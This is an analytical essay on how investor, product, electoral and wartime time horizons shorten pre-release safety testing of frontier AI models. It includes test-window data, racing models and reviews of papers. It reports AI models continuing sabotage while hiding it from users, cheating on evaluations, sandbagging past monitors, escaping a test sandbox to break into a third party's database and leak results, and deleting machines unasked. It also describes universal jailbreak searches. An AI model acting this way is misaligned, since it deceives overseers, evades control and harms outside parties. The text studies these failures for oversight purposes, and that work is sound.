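# How investor, product, electoral and wartime time horizons affect the time given to AI safety testing

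## What safety testing takes, and how much time it has been given

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI models and test new ones for danger before releasing them. They check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a company's network, whether its safeguards hold against people determined to get around them, and how it behaves when it works alone for hours. The companies mostly decide how long this testing takes. The people who influence that decision have very different time horizons. An investor may be thinking about the next funding round, a product manager about the launch, an elected official about the next election, and a defence ministry about a war that could start this year. Any of them can lengthen or shorten the testing, and how much that matters depends on what the time is used for.

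A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time a company builds it. GPT-4 was one in March 2023 but would not be one now. Safety testing checks whether a model is dangerous, through misuse or through its own behaviour, and whether its safeguards hold. It includes having virologists spend a week trying to get a pathogen recipe out of a model, but not measuring how well the model writes advertising copy.

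The test window is the time between a model being ready to test and its release or wider use. An outside evaluator is an organisation other than the developer that tests a model. Examples include METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI models can finish on their own; Apollo Research, which looks for deception; and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen reports that Anthropic gave AISI an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025 and launched the model on 29 September, so AISI's test window was at most seven days. Internal deployment is the use of a model by the developer's staff and systems before, or without, public release, as when OpenAI's researchers let an unreleased model write and run their code.

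The remaining terms concern the people who set the schedule. A planning horizon is how far ahead a decision-maker looks when weighing the results of a choice. A senator who faces voters in eighteen months and gives little thought to anything later has a planning horizon of eighteen months. A fixed date is a deadline after which delay does far more harm than it did before, such as the date of a launch event once the invitations have gone out. A team that loses three days earlier in the month before the event can make them up by hurrying, but a team that loses three days at the end misses the event.

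### What fills a test window

Testing usually begins with capability tests, which establish what a model could do for someone who meant harm. Testers often remove the safeguards for these tests, because a refusal would hide what the model can do. For example, the nonprofit SecureBio tested Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models that became generally available in July 2026, with the biological content filters disabled. OpenAI's staff asked the models 350 virology troubleshooting questions and had Sol try to find and exploit flaws in widely used software. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the models, rates all three as "High" in biology and in cybersecurity, one level below "Critical". Capability tests tend to come early because this rating determines how strong the safeguards have to be.

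Then people try to break the safeguards, which is called red-teaming. Red-teamers look for jailbreaks, wordings or tricks that get a model to help with something it should refuse. OpenAI worries most about universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests without being adapted to each one. A serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model, and an attacker who needs a new trick for each exchange has to do extra work each time.

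Tests of the model's own conduct examine what it does when nobody has asked for harm. AISI had Sol work as a research assistant on AI safety projects and found no confirmed case of sabotage. In a harder version, AISI started the model partway through work in which sabotage had already begun, and Sol continued the sabotage in about 1% of runs. In 76% of those runs, the model discussed the sabotage in its written reasoning but left it out of its messages to the user. Such results are hard to interpret because a model may recognise a test. Apollo Research found that 16% of Sol's samples contained a statement that this was an alignment test, against 43% for an early version of GPT-5.5. It cautioned that the fall could mean either that Sol was less aware of being tested or that testers could no longer see its awareness.

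The developer then fixes the weaknesses the testers found and tests again. OpenAI's automated search found one universal jailbreak that succeeded on 10% of a set of cybersecurity tasks. After OpenAI changed the safeguards, the same jailbreak succeeded on none. But AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in each of several rounds of testing with OpenAI, often within hours. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate the jailbreaks AISI had reported, and AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

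So repair and retesting could continue indefinitely, and somebody has to decide when to stop. This step also comes last, so an overrun in any earlier step leaves less time for it. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 with this step incomplete. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) recounts that AISI had found a universal jailbreak with six hours of expert work, OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem, and AISI was then unable to check the final configuration. OpenAI pointed to its own outside red-teamers, who had confirmed that the launch version blocked all the verified high-severity jailbreaks. Transformer does not attribute AISI's missing check to the release schedule, but a check that falls through just before a launch can be completed before release only if the launch is delayed.

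### What more computing power can speed up

Much of this work can run in parallel. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU-hours (measured in A100s, an older AI chip) on its automated search for jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. If the search divides cleanly, that is about 29 days on 1,000 such chips, or just under three days on 10,000. Question sets can be divided the same way. So can what OpenAI calls deployment simulation, in which the new model writes a new final reply to past conversations with an older model and software labels the results. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI also reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods to see whether any still worked, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Once a check like this exists, repeating it takes computing power but very little calendar time.

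If a model needs four days for a task, the test takes four days, even if many copies run in parallel. In OpenAI's most open-ended cybersecurity test, Sol ran research campaigns against real software for several days at a time, and OpenAI relied on this test to conclude that the model was below Critical. The short tests could not have settled that, because Sol had scored 96.7% on OpenAI's set of hacking puzzles, which left little to learn from them. As models improve, the tests that are still informative get longer, and the shortest acceptable testing period presumably does too.

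Expert judgement is also slow because people have to write the test tasks. METR (2026) tried to measure Sol's time horizon, meaning the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon is about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if those attempts are excluded (with an uncertainty range of 13 to 11,400 hours), and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. It relied instead on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond its rivals. More chips would not have helped much with this measurement, but better tasks might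 have.

Developers now use AI models to grade other models' answers, which saves experts a great deal of time. But Anthropic has warned that these graders can miss harmful information and favour longer replies, Business Standard reports. On an Anthropic benchmark for judging safety research proposals, the tested model's judgments matched those of experienced researchers in 60% of cases.

The hardest part of testing to schedule is the discovery of behaviour nobody thought to look for. During one AISI test that had no valid solution, Sol ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert in AISI's systems. Inside OpenAI, a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. It could not find them by name and destroyed work on three others without asking. People discovered these behaviours by watching the model do long and varied work, and a second week of the same question set would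 probably not have produced either.

A developer can avoid some slow tests by assuming that a model has the dangerous capability they would test for. OpenAI treated GPT-5.6 as High in biology as a precaution, while noting that further laboratory studies with human participants might change that classification. This is sensible when time is short, but it makes safety depend more on the safeguards, and so on repairing and retesting them at the end of the testing window.

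### From six months to days

The best-known account of shrinking testing times is a Financial Times report of April 2025. Citing eight people familiar with the matter, the newspaper wrote that OpenAI had cut the time its staff and outside groups had for safety tests to just days, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers had six months for GPT-4 but only days for o3, a reasoning model then close to launch. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some evaluators had less than a week, and repeats one tester's description of the practice as reckless.

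OpenAI had promised to check whether customised versions of its models could help with tasks such as making biological weapons, but the Financial Times also reported that it had done so only for older and weaker models. These checks require special datasets, extra training of the model and outside experts. A former employee also objected to the testing of checkpoints, which are intermediate versions of a model that the developer continues to change.

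OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing faster. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models, and that no common standard required the extra training. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, which sets out its risk levels.

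Automation can speed up question sets and jailbreak searches, but it does little for the kind of discovery that took two months with GPT-4. Some testers also had more than "days" with o3. METR said it spent three weeks on o3 and a smaller related model. The newspaper's sources and METR can both be right if OpenAI gave different testers different amounts of time.

The report is eighteen months old and o3 is several generations behind, so the table includes later figures alongside the report's. The rows from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5 come from miclchen, who compiled them from system cards and evaluators' reports with the help of an AI model and asks anyone who needs verified figures to check the originals. The table omits many models that had outside testing of undisclosed length.

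| Model and release | Window | Who reported it | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | six months | Financial Times, as retold by The Decoder | time for testing before release |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | "a number of weeks" | Google DeepMind | outside groups' access to one version |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | about 2.5 months | miclchen's inference from OpenAI's dates | from the start of red-teaming to launch, on changing versions |
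| o1-mini and o1-preview, September 2024 | 12 days and 6 days | METR | from METR's first access to the end of its tests |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | 7 days | OpenAI | METR's access to an earlier version |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | about one week | METR | most of METR's work |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | 15 days, or three weeks | OpenAI; METR | evaluation work |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | three weeks, with access from four weeks before release | METR | METR's tests |
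| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 7 days | Anthropic | from AISI's first access to launch |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | two weeks | METR | METR's tests |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 8 days | Anthropic | AISI's tests |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 3 working days; one week | Anthropic | AISI's tests; those of its US counterpart, CAISI |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 8 days | OpenAI | SecureBio's tests of two early versions |
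| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | more than a month, from 3 June | OpenAI | four private firms looking for jailbreaks |

Testing time fell most sharply between spring and autumn 2024, from a couple of months to about a week. Part of this fall may be an artefact, since the early rows cover broad red-teaming programmes and many of the later ones cover METR alone. After that, testing windows ranged from three working days to five weeks, with no steady trend. The record supports the claim that windows of a week or two have become common, but not the stronger claim that each new model gets less time than the last.

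The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) calls at least 20 business days, or four weeks, appropriate for testing most systemic risks. AEF-1, a standard published the same year, says assessments of substantially new systems often need that long. Since the start of 2025, only METR's access to GPT-5 and the private red-teaming of GPT-5.6 have reached four full weeks. METR actively worked on GPT-5 for three of its four weeks.

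Claude Opus 4.6 is the clearest case of a testing period too short for the work required. Apollo Research received a first version on 24 January 2026, twelve days before launch, and miclchen notes that it had less than twelve days for actual testing. Apollo expected to need a significant amount of time to develop the necessary experiments, and it gave no formal assessment. Readers cannot tell from the published results of the completed tests what a formal assessment would have found.

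### What testers described in 2026

Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that in July 2026 some testers said they were getting far less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. It also reports several complaints unrelated to time. Researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testers, and the developer caps how much they can use it, so they hit the limit long before they run out of ideas for tests. Larger tests use more computing power, and some groups can no longer afford them.

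Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, described other costs to Axios. EquiStamp had received a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, built on unpublished software flaws. To do that responsibly, he said, the company would have to buy information about such flaws on the exploit market for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million before any testing began.

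These complaints are probably accurate, and so is OpenAI's account of giving its red-teamers a month to test GPT-5.6, which it called its most extensive evaluation period yet. OpenAI chose four private firms for that work, and other testers, there or at other companies, may have had different terms. Government restrictions may also have lengthened the testing period, since AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* lists GPT-5.6 among the models whose public release the US government restricted in 2026.

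Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said that testing windows are short and access is limited because developers let outsiders in voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them. Testers can ask for another two weeks but cannot require it. METR evaluated Sol under a non-disclosure agreement that gave OpenAI's legal and communications staff approval over the published account. METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

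### What a count of days leaves out

How much testing fits into a week depends on the number of testers and their access to the model. Ten people with unlimited access get more done in five days than two people with capped access do in a month. If a test needs 5,000 runs and the developer allows 500 a day, it takes ten days no matter how many staff are available.

How much testers can see of a system's workings also matters, perhaps more than the length of the testing window. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave its private red-teamers the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations and live readings from the classifiers that flag dangerous content, neither of which a real attacker has. This access lets testers see at once which part of the defence an attempt has triggered, which removes much of the usual trial and error. OpenAI adds that the red-teaming firms had worked on many earlier launches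 and so did not start from scratch. A new firm would need some of the window to learn the system.

Testing early versions also makes it harder to count how much time testers had. A developer can give testers more time by handing over an unfinished model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, whose red-teamers worked on successive snapshots from early March 2024. This lets testers find problems while there is still time to fix them, but some of their findings may not apply to the released version. AISI had this problem with GPT-5.5, whose safeguards it tested in a different configuration from the one the public received.

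Finally, a model can make extra testing time useless by deliberately underperforming. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when instructed to do this in a test, could do so without its monitors noticing. So far the evidence is largely about models that were instructed to underperform, and OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate safety restrictions overall. But if a model underperformed unprompted, doubling the testing time would double the number of misleading results. Deployment simulation is one of the few methods that seem to help, because it uses real conversations and the model's reasoning very rarely mentions a test.

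### Danger that starts before release

Every window in the table ends at public release. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, thinks this is the wrong endpoint. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," he wrote in a post that Axios quotes. He argues that a capable model with bad aims would do damage earlier, during training or the developer's own tests.

Two incidents that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 partly support his argument. In one, a stronger unreleased model and versions of GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails cheated on a test of their hacking ability. They escaped their isolated environment and broke into a database that held the answers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In the other, an unreleased model that had been instructed to keep its benchmark results private got onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a public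 site for sharing code. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes both incidents and notes that OpenAI made the GitHub one public at least ten weeks after it happened. A longer wait before public release would not have prevented either incident. It is doubtful that the models had bad aims, as Hobbhahn's argument supposes, because overeager pursuit of a test score would explain the Hugging Face break-in well enough, but the break-in harmed a third party whatever the motive.

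Researchers made this argument before the incidents happened. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) called for earlier tests of dangerous capabilities and for forecasts before training starts, instead of treating any unreleased model as safe. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) points out that the most advanced systems will run first inside the companies that develop them, so any risks they carry will appear there first. METR's paper grants that testing before release is probably necessary and can prevent many harms that begin when the public gets access, such as criminals using a model for cyberattacks. But theft of the model, misuse by an insider and misbehaviour by the model itself can begin on the day staff first give it tools and a task.

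By September 2026, OpenAI had created a separate test window before internal use. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra models had to go through alignment tests that could block their internal use, then a period of restricted deployment, before staff could use them widely as coding agents. A delay at this point affects the company differently from a late launch, because its own researchers go without their best tool. The law requires much less. California's SB 53, now in force, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, require developers to describe how they manage the risks of internal use, but Transformer reports that neither sets a minimum standard for managing those risks.

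Testing earlier carries its own risk, since the Hugging Face break-in happened during a safety test. The longer a capable model is tested in a weak enclosure, the more time it has to get out, and Chan doubts that anyone can build an enclosure that holds something much smarter than its builders. AI Futures Notes tentatively makes a different objection, that delaying only the public release widens the gap between the models a company uses privately and the ones everybody else can see. If that is right, adding a month of testing just before release protects against outside misuse but also gives the developer another month as the only one with the model. Adding the month before internal use would not widen the gap in that way, because the developer's staff would be waiting too.

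## How a time horizon turns into less testing

Somebody has to decide how long to test a system before internal use or public release. That decision depends on what another week of testing would find and what would be lost by waiting. Discounting and the risk of being overtaken both increase that loss. A fixed date can shorten testing without anyone making this comparison.

### Discounting, being overtaken, and fixed dates

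Discounting means counting a result for less the later it comes. An investor who wants a 30% annual return treats $130 in a year's time as worth $100 now. For that investor, delaying a $1 billion release by a week lowers its present value by about $5 million. Discounting also shrinks future harm, so a $1 billion legal bill that arrives five years after a careless release counts as about $270 million today. Impatience can therefore shorten testing more by making distant harm look small than by making the wait expensive. An extreme case is an official who gives no weight to harm that appears after the next election.

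A developer that is still testing may also see a rival release a better model first. The resulting loss is sudden and its timing is unpredictable, and it can be large if customers sign long contracts with whoever is ahead. Even a company that cared equally about every year until 2100 would hurry if it could permanently lose the market by waiting a month. A government has the same kind of worry if a war might start before a system is ready to use.

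A fixed launch date reduces testing in a different way, because testing comes last. Suppose a company plans to finish training a model on 1 March, test it for eight weeks and launch it on 26 April. If training runs six weeks over and the launch date doesn't move, only two weeks are left for testing. For a training run planned to take six months, an overrun of less than a quarter has cut the testing time by three quarters. Most of the lost time would have gone to repairing and retesting the safeguards, since those steps come at the end.

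In this example, testing could be cut short without anyone deciding that the model needed less of it. To prevent that, someone would have had to move the launch and explain the change to everyone who had planned around the date. The length of the company's planning horizon made no difference. A company that plans ten years ahead but cannot move a launch that is two weeks away will test for two weeks, while one that plans a year ahead and has promised no launch date can test for the full eight weeks.

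*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a related division, splitting the pressure to race into discounting, the contest for the prize, and the danger that each developer's speed creates for everyone else. The last part explains why developers go faster than they would if they bore all the harm themselves. The division does not treat fixed dates separately, and they are easy to miss in a model where each competitor chooses its own speed.

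### A simple model of when to stop testing

The following model illustrates how long a decision-maker would test if each week of testing removed some danger but also carried some risk of losing the lead. The model does not come from a published study, and its numbers are round guesses.

Let V be the value of the release to the decision-maker, and let φ be the share of that value lost if a rival overtakes. The weekly chance rate of that loss is h, so the chance that it has not happened after T weeks is e^(−hT). Let A be the harm the decision-maker would expect to bear from releasing the model untested. Testing removes that harm at a weekly rate k, which leaves A·e^(−kT) after T weeks. The expected value of releasing after T weeks is then:

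(1 − φ)V + φV·e^(−hT) − A·e^(−kT)

The developer keeps the first term whatever happens and the second only if nobody has overtaken it. The third is the harm that testing has not yet removed. Testing a little longer reduces that harm at a rate of kA·e^(−kT) per week and costs φhV·e^(−hT) per week in expected losses. It pays to continue as long as the reduction is larger than the cost, so the best time to stop is when the two are equal:

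kA·e^(−kT) = φhV·e^(−hT)

Dividing both sides by φhV·e^(−kT) gives kA/(φhV) = e^((k−h)T), and taking logarithms gives the best test time:

T = ln(kA/(φhV)) / (k − h)

The formula gives the best test time when k is larger than h. If the result is negative, the developer loses more than it gains from even the first week of testing, so the best test time is zero. If h is larger than k, the lead disappears faster than the danger, and the formula doesn't give a best time. In that case, a developer that would lose more from being overtaken than from the harm does best to release at once.

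The product φh is the share of a release's value that the decision-maker expects to lose by waiting one more week. Discounting fits the same formula if φ is 1, because it shrinks the whole value a little each week.

In the worked example, k is 0.25, so testing removes about 22% of the remaining danger each week. Setting A to half of V makes the expected harm from an untested release half the value of the release. A four-year term is modeled as a constant chance of leaving office, with an average of four years until departure.

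| Situation | h per week | φ | Best test time | Danger left at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% annual discount rate | 0.005 | 1 | 13 weeks | 4% |
| Four-year term of office | 0.005 | 1 | 13 weeks | 4% |
| 50% chance of war within a year | 0.013 | 1 | 9.5 weeks | 9% |
| Lead with a median life of seven weeks | 0.099 | 1 | 1.5 weeks | 68% |
| War expected in eight weeks | 0.125 | 1 | none | 100% |
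| Lead with a median life of seven weeks, a fifth of the value at stake | 0.099 | 0.2 | 12 weeks | 5% |

An investor's discount rate and an official's term of office barely matter here. An investor would have to demand a return of about 17,000% a year for impatience alone to make 1.5 weeks the best test time. If the guesses are anywhere near right, a short lead explains the now common test windows of a week or two much better than ordinary impatience does. The research group Epoch AI publishes figures on how long leading models stay ahead, which would be a natural way to set h.

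The best test time also depends on whether "war expected in eight weeks" refers to the average wait or the median. Here it means the average, which under this kind of risk puts the median at five and a half weeks, and the best test time is zero. If eight weeks were the median, the best test time would be about two weeks.

A fixed launch date limits testing time, even if the formula recommends more. In the earlier example, eight weeks of testing would have left 14% of the danger, while the two weeks available leave 61%. Postponing the launch by six weeks would reduce the expected harm by an amount equal to about 24% of the release's value. A company that did this calculation would postpone unless missing the date cost it more than that. It should therefore postpone if missing the date would merely be embarrassing.

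### Why the length of a horizon cannot settle a ranking

The last row of the table differs from the fourth only in φ. If a developer that loses its lead keeps four fifths of the value, its best test time rises from 1.5 weeks to about 12 weeks. That is longer than the best test time for a government facing a 50% yearly chance of war with everything at stake, even though the developer will probably lose its lead within weeks and the war may never come.

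Part of this jump comes from the model's assumption that a rival can overtake only once. After about ten weeks, the loss has probably happened, so the developer has little reason left to hurry. If customers instead left gradually, and the release lost a steady 2% of its value each week, the developer's best test time would be about seven weeks, which is again shorter than the government's. Which of the two tests longer depends on whether a company that delays loses its customers all at once or gradually.

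The size of the harm, A, matters as much. With a seven-week lead and everything at stake, a decision-maker tests for six weeks if A equals V and not at all if A is a quarter of V. The same change cuts the 30% discounter's testing only from 16 weeks to 10. A includes only the harm that the decision-maker would bear, so a company that expects to pay for a cyberattack carried out with its model has a larger A than one that expects the victims to pay for the same attack.

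Faster testing shortens the test window for the patient investor but lengthens it for the developer with the short lead. If k doubles to 0.5, the patient investor's window falls from 13 weeks to 8, because the testing is finished sooner. The developer's window rises from 1.5 weeks to 2.3, because each week now achieves enough to justify more of the risk of being overtaken. OpenAI's reply that automation had sped up its testing could therefore explain a shorter window at a company in no hurry, but at a company afraid of being overtaken, faster testing should, if anything, have made the window longer.

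Nobody has published a measurement of k for a frontier model that could settle this, and the rate probably isn't constant. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two states racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. It similarly assumes that safety improves with research time, but that each extra week adds less than the one before. The paper leaves the best release date to future work. Diminishing returns seem reasonable for question sets and jailbreak searches, but they fit badly with the account of the tester who said that some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities turned up only two months in. If the worst problems take longest to find, cutting testing from eight weeks to two could lose nearly all of its benefit.

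Delaying a release can also have benefits unrelated to finding faults. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Oracle's Gambit* that existing safety frameworks govern whether a developer releases an AI model, but not when. In their model, a lab can give early access to people who defend computer systems, so that they get ahead before attackers have the same tool. The lab weighs that head start against what it loses by releasing late. For an AI model that is good at hacking, the best delay could be longer than testing alone would justify.

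Ranking investors, product teams, officials and armies therefore requires knowing what each would lose by waiting, how much of the harm each would bear, and whether there is a fixed deadline. The formula shows which of these factors would change the answer, but the guesses in it are too rough to determine whether a particular company should test for nine weeks or twelve.

### Races to a near prize and a distant one

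The distance to a prize is also a time horizon, and Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, modelled how it affects teams' willingness to cut corners. Teams race to complete W steps of development. A team that follows safety precautions pays for them and completes one step per round, while a team that ignores them avoids that expense and completes s steps. In each round the teams share a small benefit b from the products they have so far, and the first to finish takes a much larger prize B. A team that always ignores precautions has a probability p_r of a setback that wipes out its earnings, and one that ignores them half of the time runs half that risk. If others discover the unsafe work, the team earns nothing that round.

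The model has 100 teams, which tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. Some teams are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others start safe and then do whatever their rival did in the previous round.

In a short race, the prize far outweighs the teams' steady income. If the prize (B) is 10,000 and the race lasts 100 rounds (W), the prize is worth 100 per round, compared with a steady income (b) of 4 per round. If the race lasts a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round, so the teams care about their steady income instead. When the risk of a setback is 60%, unsafe teams come to dominate the short race, while safe and conditionally safe teams come to dominate the long one.

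Two thresholds describe the short race. If everyone is safe, two rivals split the prize after W rounds. If everyone is unsafe they still split it, but they get there s times as fast and survive with probability 1 − p_r. Safe work is therefore better for the teams as a group when:

p_r > 1 − 1/s

But a lone unsafe team does better than that comparison suggests, because it takes the whole prize from a safe rival. Counting one race against each kind of opponent, an unsafe team collects three half-prizes and a safe team collects one. Safe work spreads through the population only when:

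p_r > 1 − 1/(3s)

Between the two thresholds, all the teams cut corners even though they would all be better off if everyone worked safely. If cutting corners makes a team 50% faster, this zone covers setback risks from 33% to 78%. With five teams in the race instead of two, the upper end rises to 94% because at least one team is more likely to cut corners and win.

A 50% gain in speed is far more than a frontier developer would get by skipping its final tests. If dropping a two-week test shortens a seventeen-week development cycle to fifteen weeks, s is about 1.13, and by the same formulas the zone widens to cover risks from about 12% to 71%. Safe work becomes better for the group at much lower risks, because the teams give up less speed. But a team can still gain by cutting corners, because the winner takes the whole prize even if it wins by a day (φ = 1 in the earlier illustration).

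In the long race the problem can reverse. With no monitoring and b at four times the cost of safety, conditionally safe work spreads once the setback risk exceeds 25%, although the teams would earn more from unsafe work until the risk reached 50%. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should encourage risk-taking in such cases. That advice depends on measuring welfare by the teams' average earnings. They consider setbacks that also hurt a team's rivals, but leave out the people outside the race whom an unsafe model might harm. Those people matter most for AI safety testing, so the finding that low-risk races should go faster carries little weight here.

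The model also has no release date or test window, only teams that are safe or unsafe in each round. In it, believing that the prize is near makes corner-cutting spread at levels of risk where it would not spread if the prize were distant. Han and colleagues note that talk about how close AGI is might change the course of the race. The size of the prize can have a similar effect. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that firms race towards AGI when the market exceeds a critical size, even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value.

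The amount of unsafe work also depends on who competes with whom. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, ran the same game on networks. Unsafe work became much less common when a few teams had many competitors and most had few, but changed very little when every team had the same number. The few leading AI developers mostly compete directly with one another, which looks more like the original model than the uneven networks.

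### When the first to release keeps most of the market

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) models the choice of a launch date rather than the choice between safe and unsafe work. Qi labels the preprint preliminary and incomplete, and no journal has reviewed it. In the model, two firms each develop an AI system that gets better the longer they work on it. The first to release gets a share α of the market, and the other gets the rest.

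A firm without a rival would wait to release its model until the model was improving only as fast as the discount rate was shrinking its value. A firm with a rival also has to compare releasing first with releasing second. Very early on, the model is so poor that the firm would rather let its rival go first and release a good one later. As the model improves, releasing first becomes more attractive, until the two options are equally good. The first release happens at that point, because a firm that waited longer would expect its rival to go first.

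In Qi's example, the first mover gets 70% of the market and the discount rate is 0.1 per unit of time. A single firm would release at time 2.40 and a planner who counted the harm to society would release at 2.64, but two competing firms release at 0.38. The units are arbitrary, so only the proportions are meaningful. Nearly all of the lost time comes from the fear of being second rather than from ignoring the harm. By the same equations, even a first-mover share of only 55% brings the release forward to about 1.05. If the share is 70% and a third firm competes, the release comes at about 0.17.

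Qi says that both firms release at the early date. But by the example's numbers, a firm would earn more by following at 2.40 than by splitting the market at 0.38, so it seems more likely that one firm would rush its release and the other would wait.

Qi argues in the preprint that mandatory delays backfire. The argument assumes that a law makes firms wait for a set period between announcing that a model is finished and releasing it, and that development stops at the announcement. Firms would then announce earlier by the length of the wait and release a worse model at the same time as before. If this were right, it would be a serious objection to legal waiting periods.

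The preprint's conclusion does not follow from its equations. The waiting period reduces the value of leading and the value of following by the same factor, so it cancels out when a firm compares them. Qi's appendix cancels the factor but still gives the earlier announcement date. With this error corrected, firms would announce a model when they would otherwise have released it, and the waiting period would delay its release without changing its quality.

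Qi's conclusion also depends heavily on the assumption that development stops during the wait. Qi says that if firms could keep improving their models during that time, a delay would improve quality. He compares the frozen model to a drug under review, which its makers cannot reformulate. Developers can usually make some changes during a test window. OpenAI changed the safeguards on GPT-5.6 after testers broke them, and such changes are much of the reason for testing. A waiting period that allowed repairs would have some of the benefit that Qi's version rules out.

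Qi also treats quality and safety as the same thing, assuming that a better AI model is always less harmful. But frontier models can become more dangerous as they improve, and a firm that spent the extra time making its model better at hacking would not have made it safer. Qi does not represent testing as a separate activity.

A long wait before release may also undermine agreements to slow down. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), rivals who have made such an agreement can see each other's progress only after the lag between developing a capability internally and releasing it. A longer lag lets a firm that breaks the agreement build a bigger lead before its rival can respond, which makes breaking it more tempting. A waiting period before public release would presumably lengthen that lag, unless the firms also had to tell each other or a regulator what they were running internally.

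### How people behave when a rival gets ahead

These models assume that competitors respond to incentives in a particular way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested this assumption by having people play for money in a version of the race. It analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 people, who were recruited online and matched in pairs.

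Each player ran an imaginary company and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in each round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, for an average of nine rounds. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything, and this was more likely the more often the winner had chosen Unsafe. For a player who had always chosen Unsafe, the risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

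At a risk of 90%, two players who always chose Safe would expect to earn 59 units each, and two who always chose Unsafe about 7. Players still chose Unsafe 56% of the time, the same share as at a risk of 60%, compared with 64% at a risk of 10%. One likely reason is that a single Unsafe choice in nine rounds was enough to beat a rival who always chose Safe, instead of tying, and even in the 90% group it brought only a 10% chance of a setback.

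Neither of the researchers' two preregistered predictions was confirmed. People did not behave more safely at 90% than at 60%, and their general attitude to risk, measured with a separate gambling task, did not predict their choices. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing that people were not behaving as the original model predicted.

The finding in the title comes from exploratory analysis and is weak. In one version of the statistical model, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round (p = 0.048). Leaving out the player's first choice of the game made the effect smaller and no longer significant (p = 0.113). If the player had just chosen Unsafe, each step behind lowered the odds of choosing it again. In a simpler version of the model, players who were ahead were slightly more likely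 to choose Unsafe.

The rival's last move was a better predictor. In the simpler model, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. The effect remained in more complicated versions of the model, though a separate analysis that the researchers had planned in advance found a smaller effect that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Fernández Domingos and Han caution that these are associations, since each choice depends on the whole history of the game. Still, the results suggest that people tend to match a rival who cuts corners, which is closer to fear of being overtaken than to impatience.

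A twenty-minute online game is very different from a company's decision about whether to delay a launch. The players risked only their own small winnings, and their choices could not harm anyone outside the pair. Because every group faced the same competition and the same rule for ending the race, the experiment cannot show whether competition made people less careful or whether a shorter horizon would have. To test the effect of a shorter horizon, researchers could tell some pairs that the race would last about five rounds and others that it would last about fifty, and keep the prize the same.

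## Investors: runways, funding rounds, stock listings and computing contracts

An investor's ordinary impatience barely shortened testing in the worked example, but investors also face deadlines. A venture fund has to pay back its backers by a certain year, and a start-up that fails to raise money runs out of cash in a certain month. Such a deadline can determine a launch date, but only if several people each decide to pass the pressure on.

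### From an investor's date to a launch date

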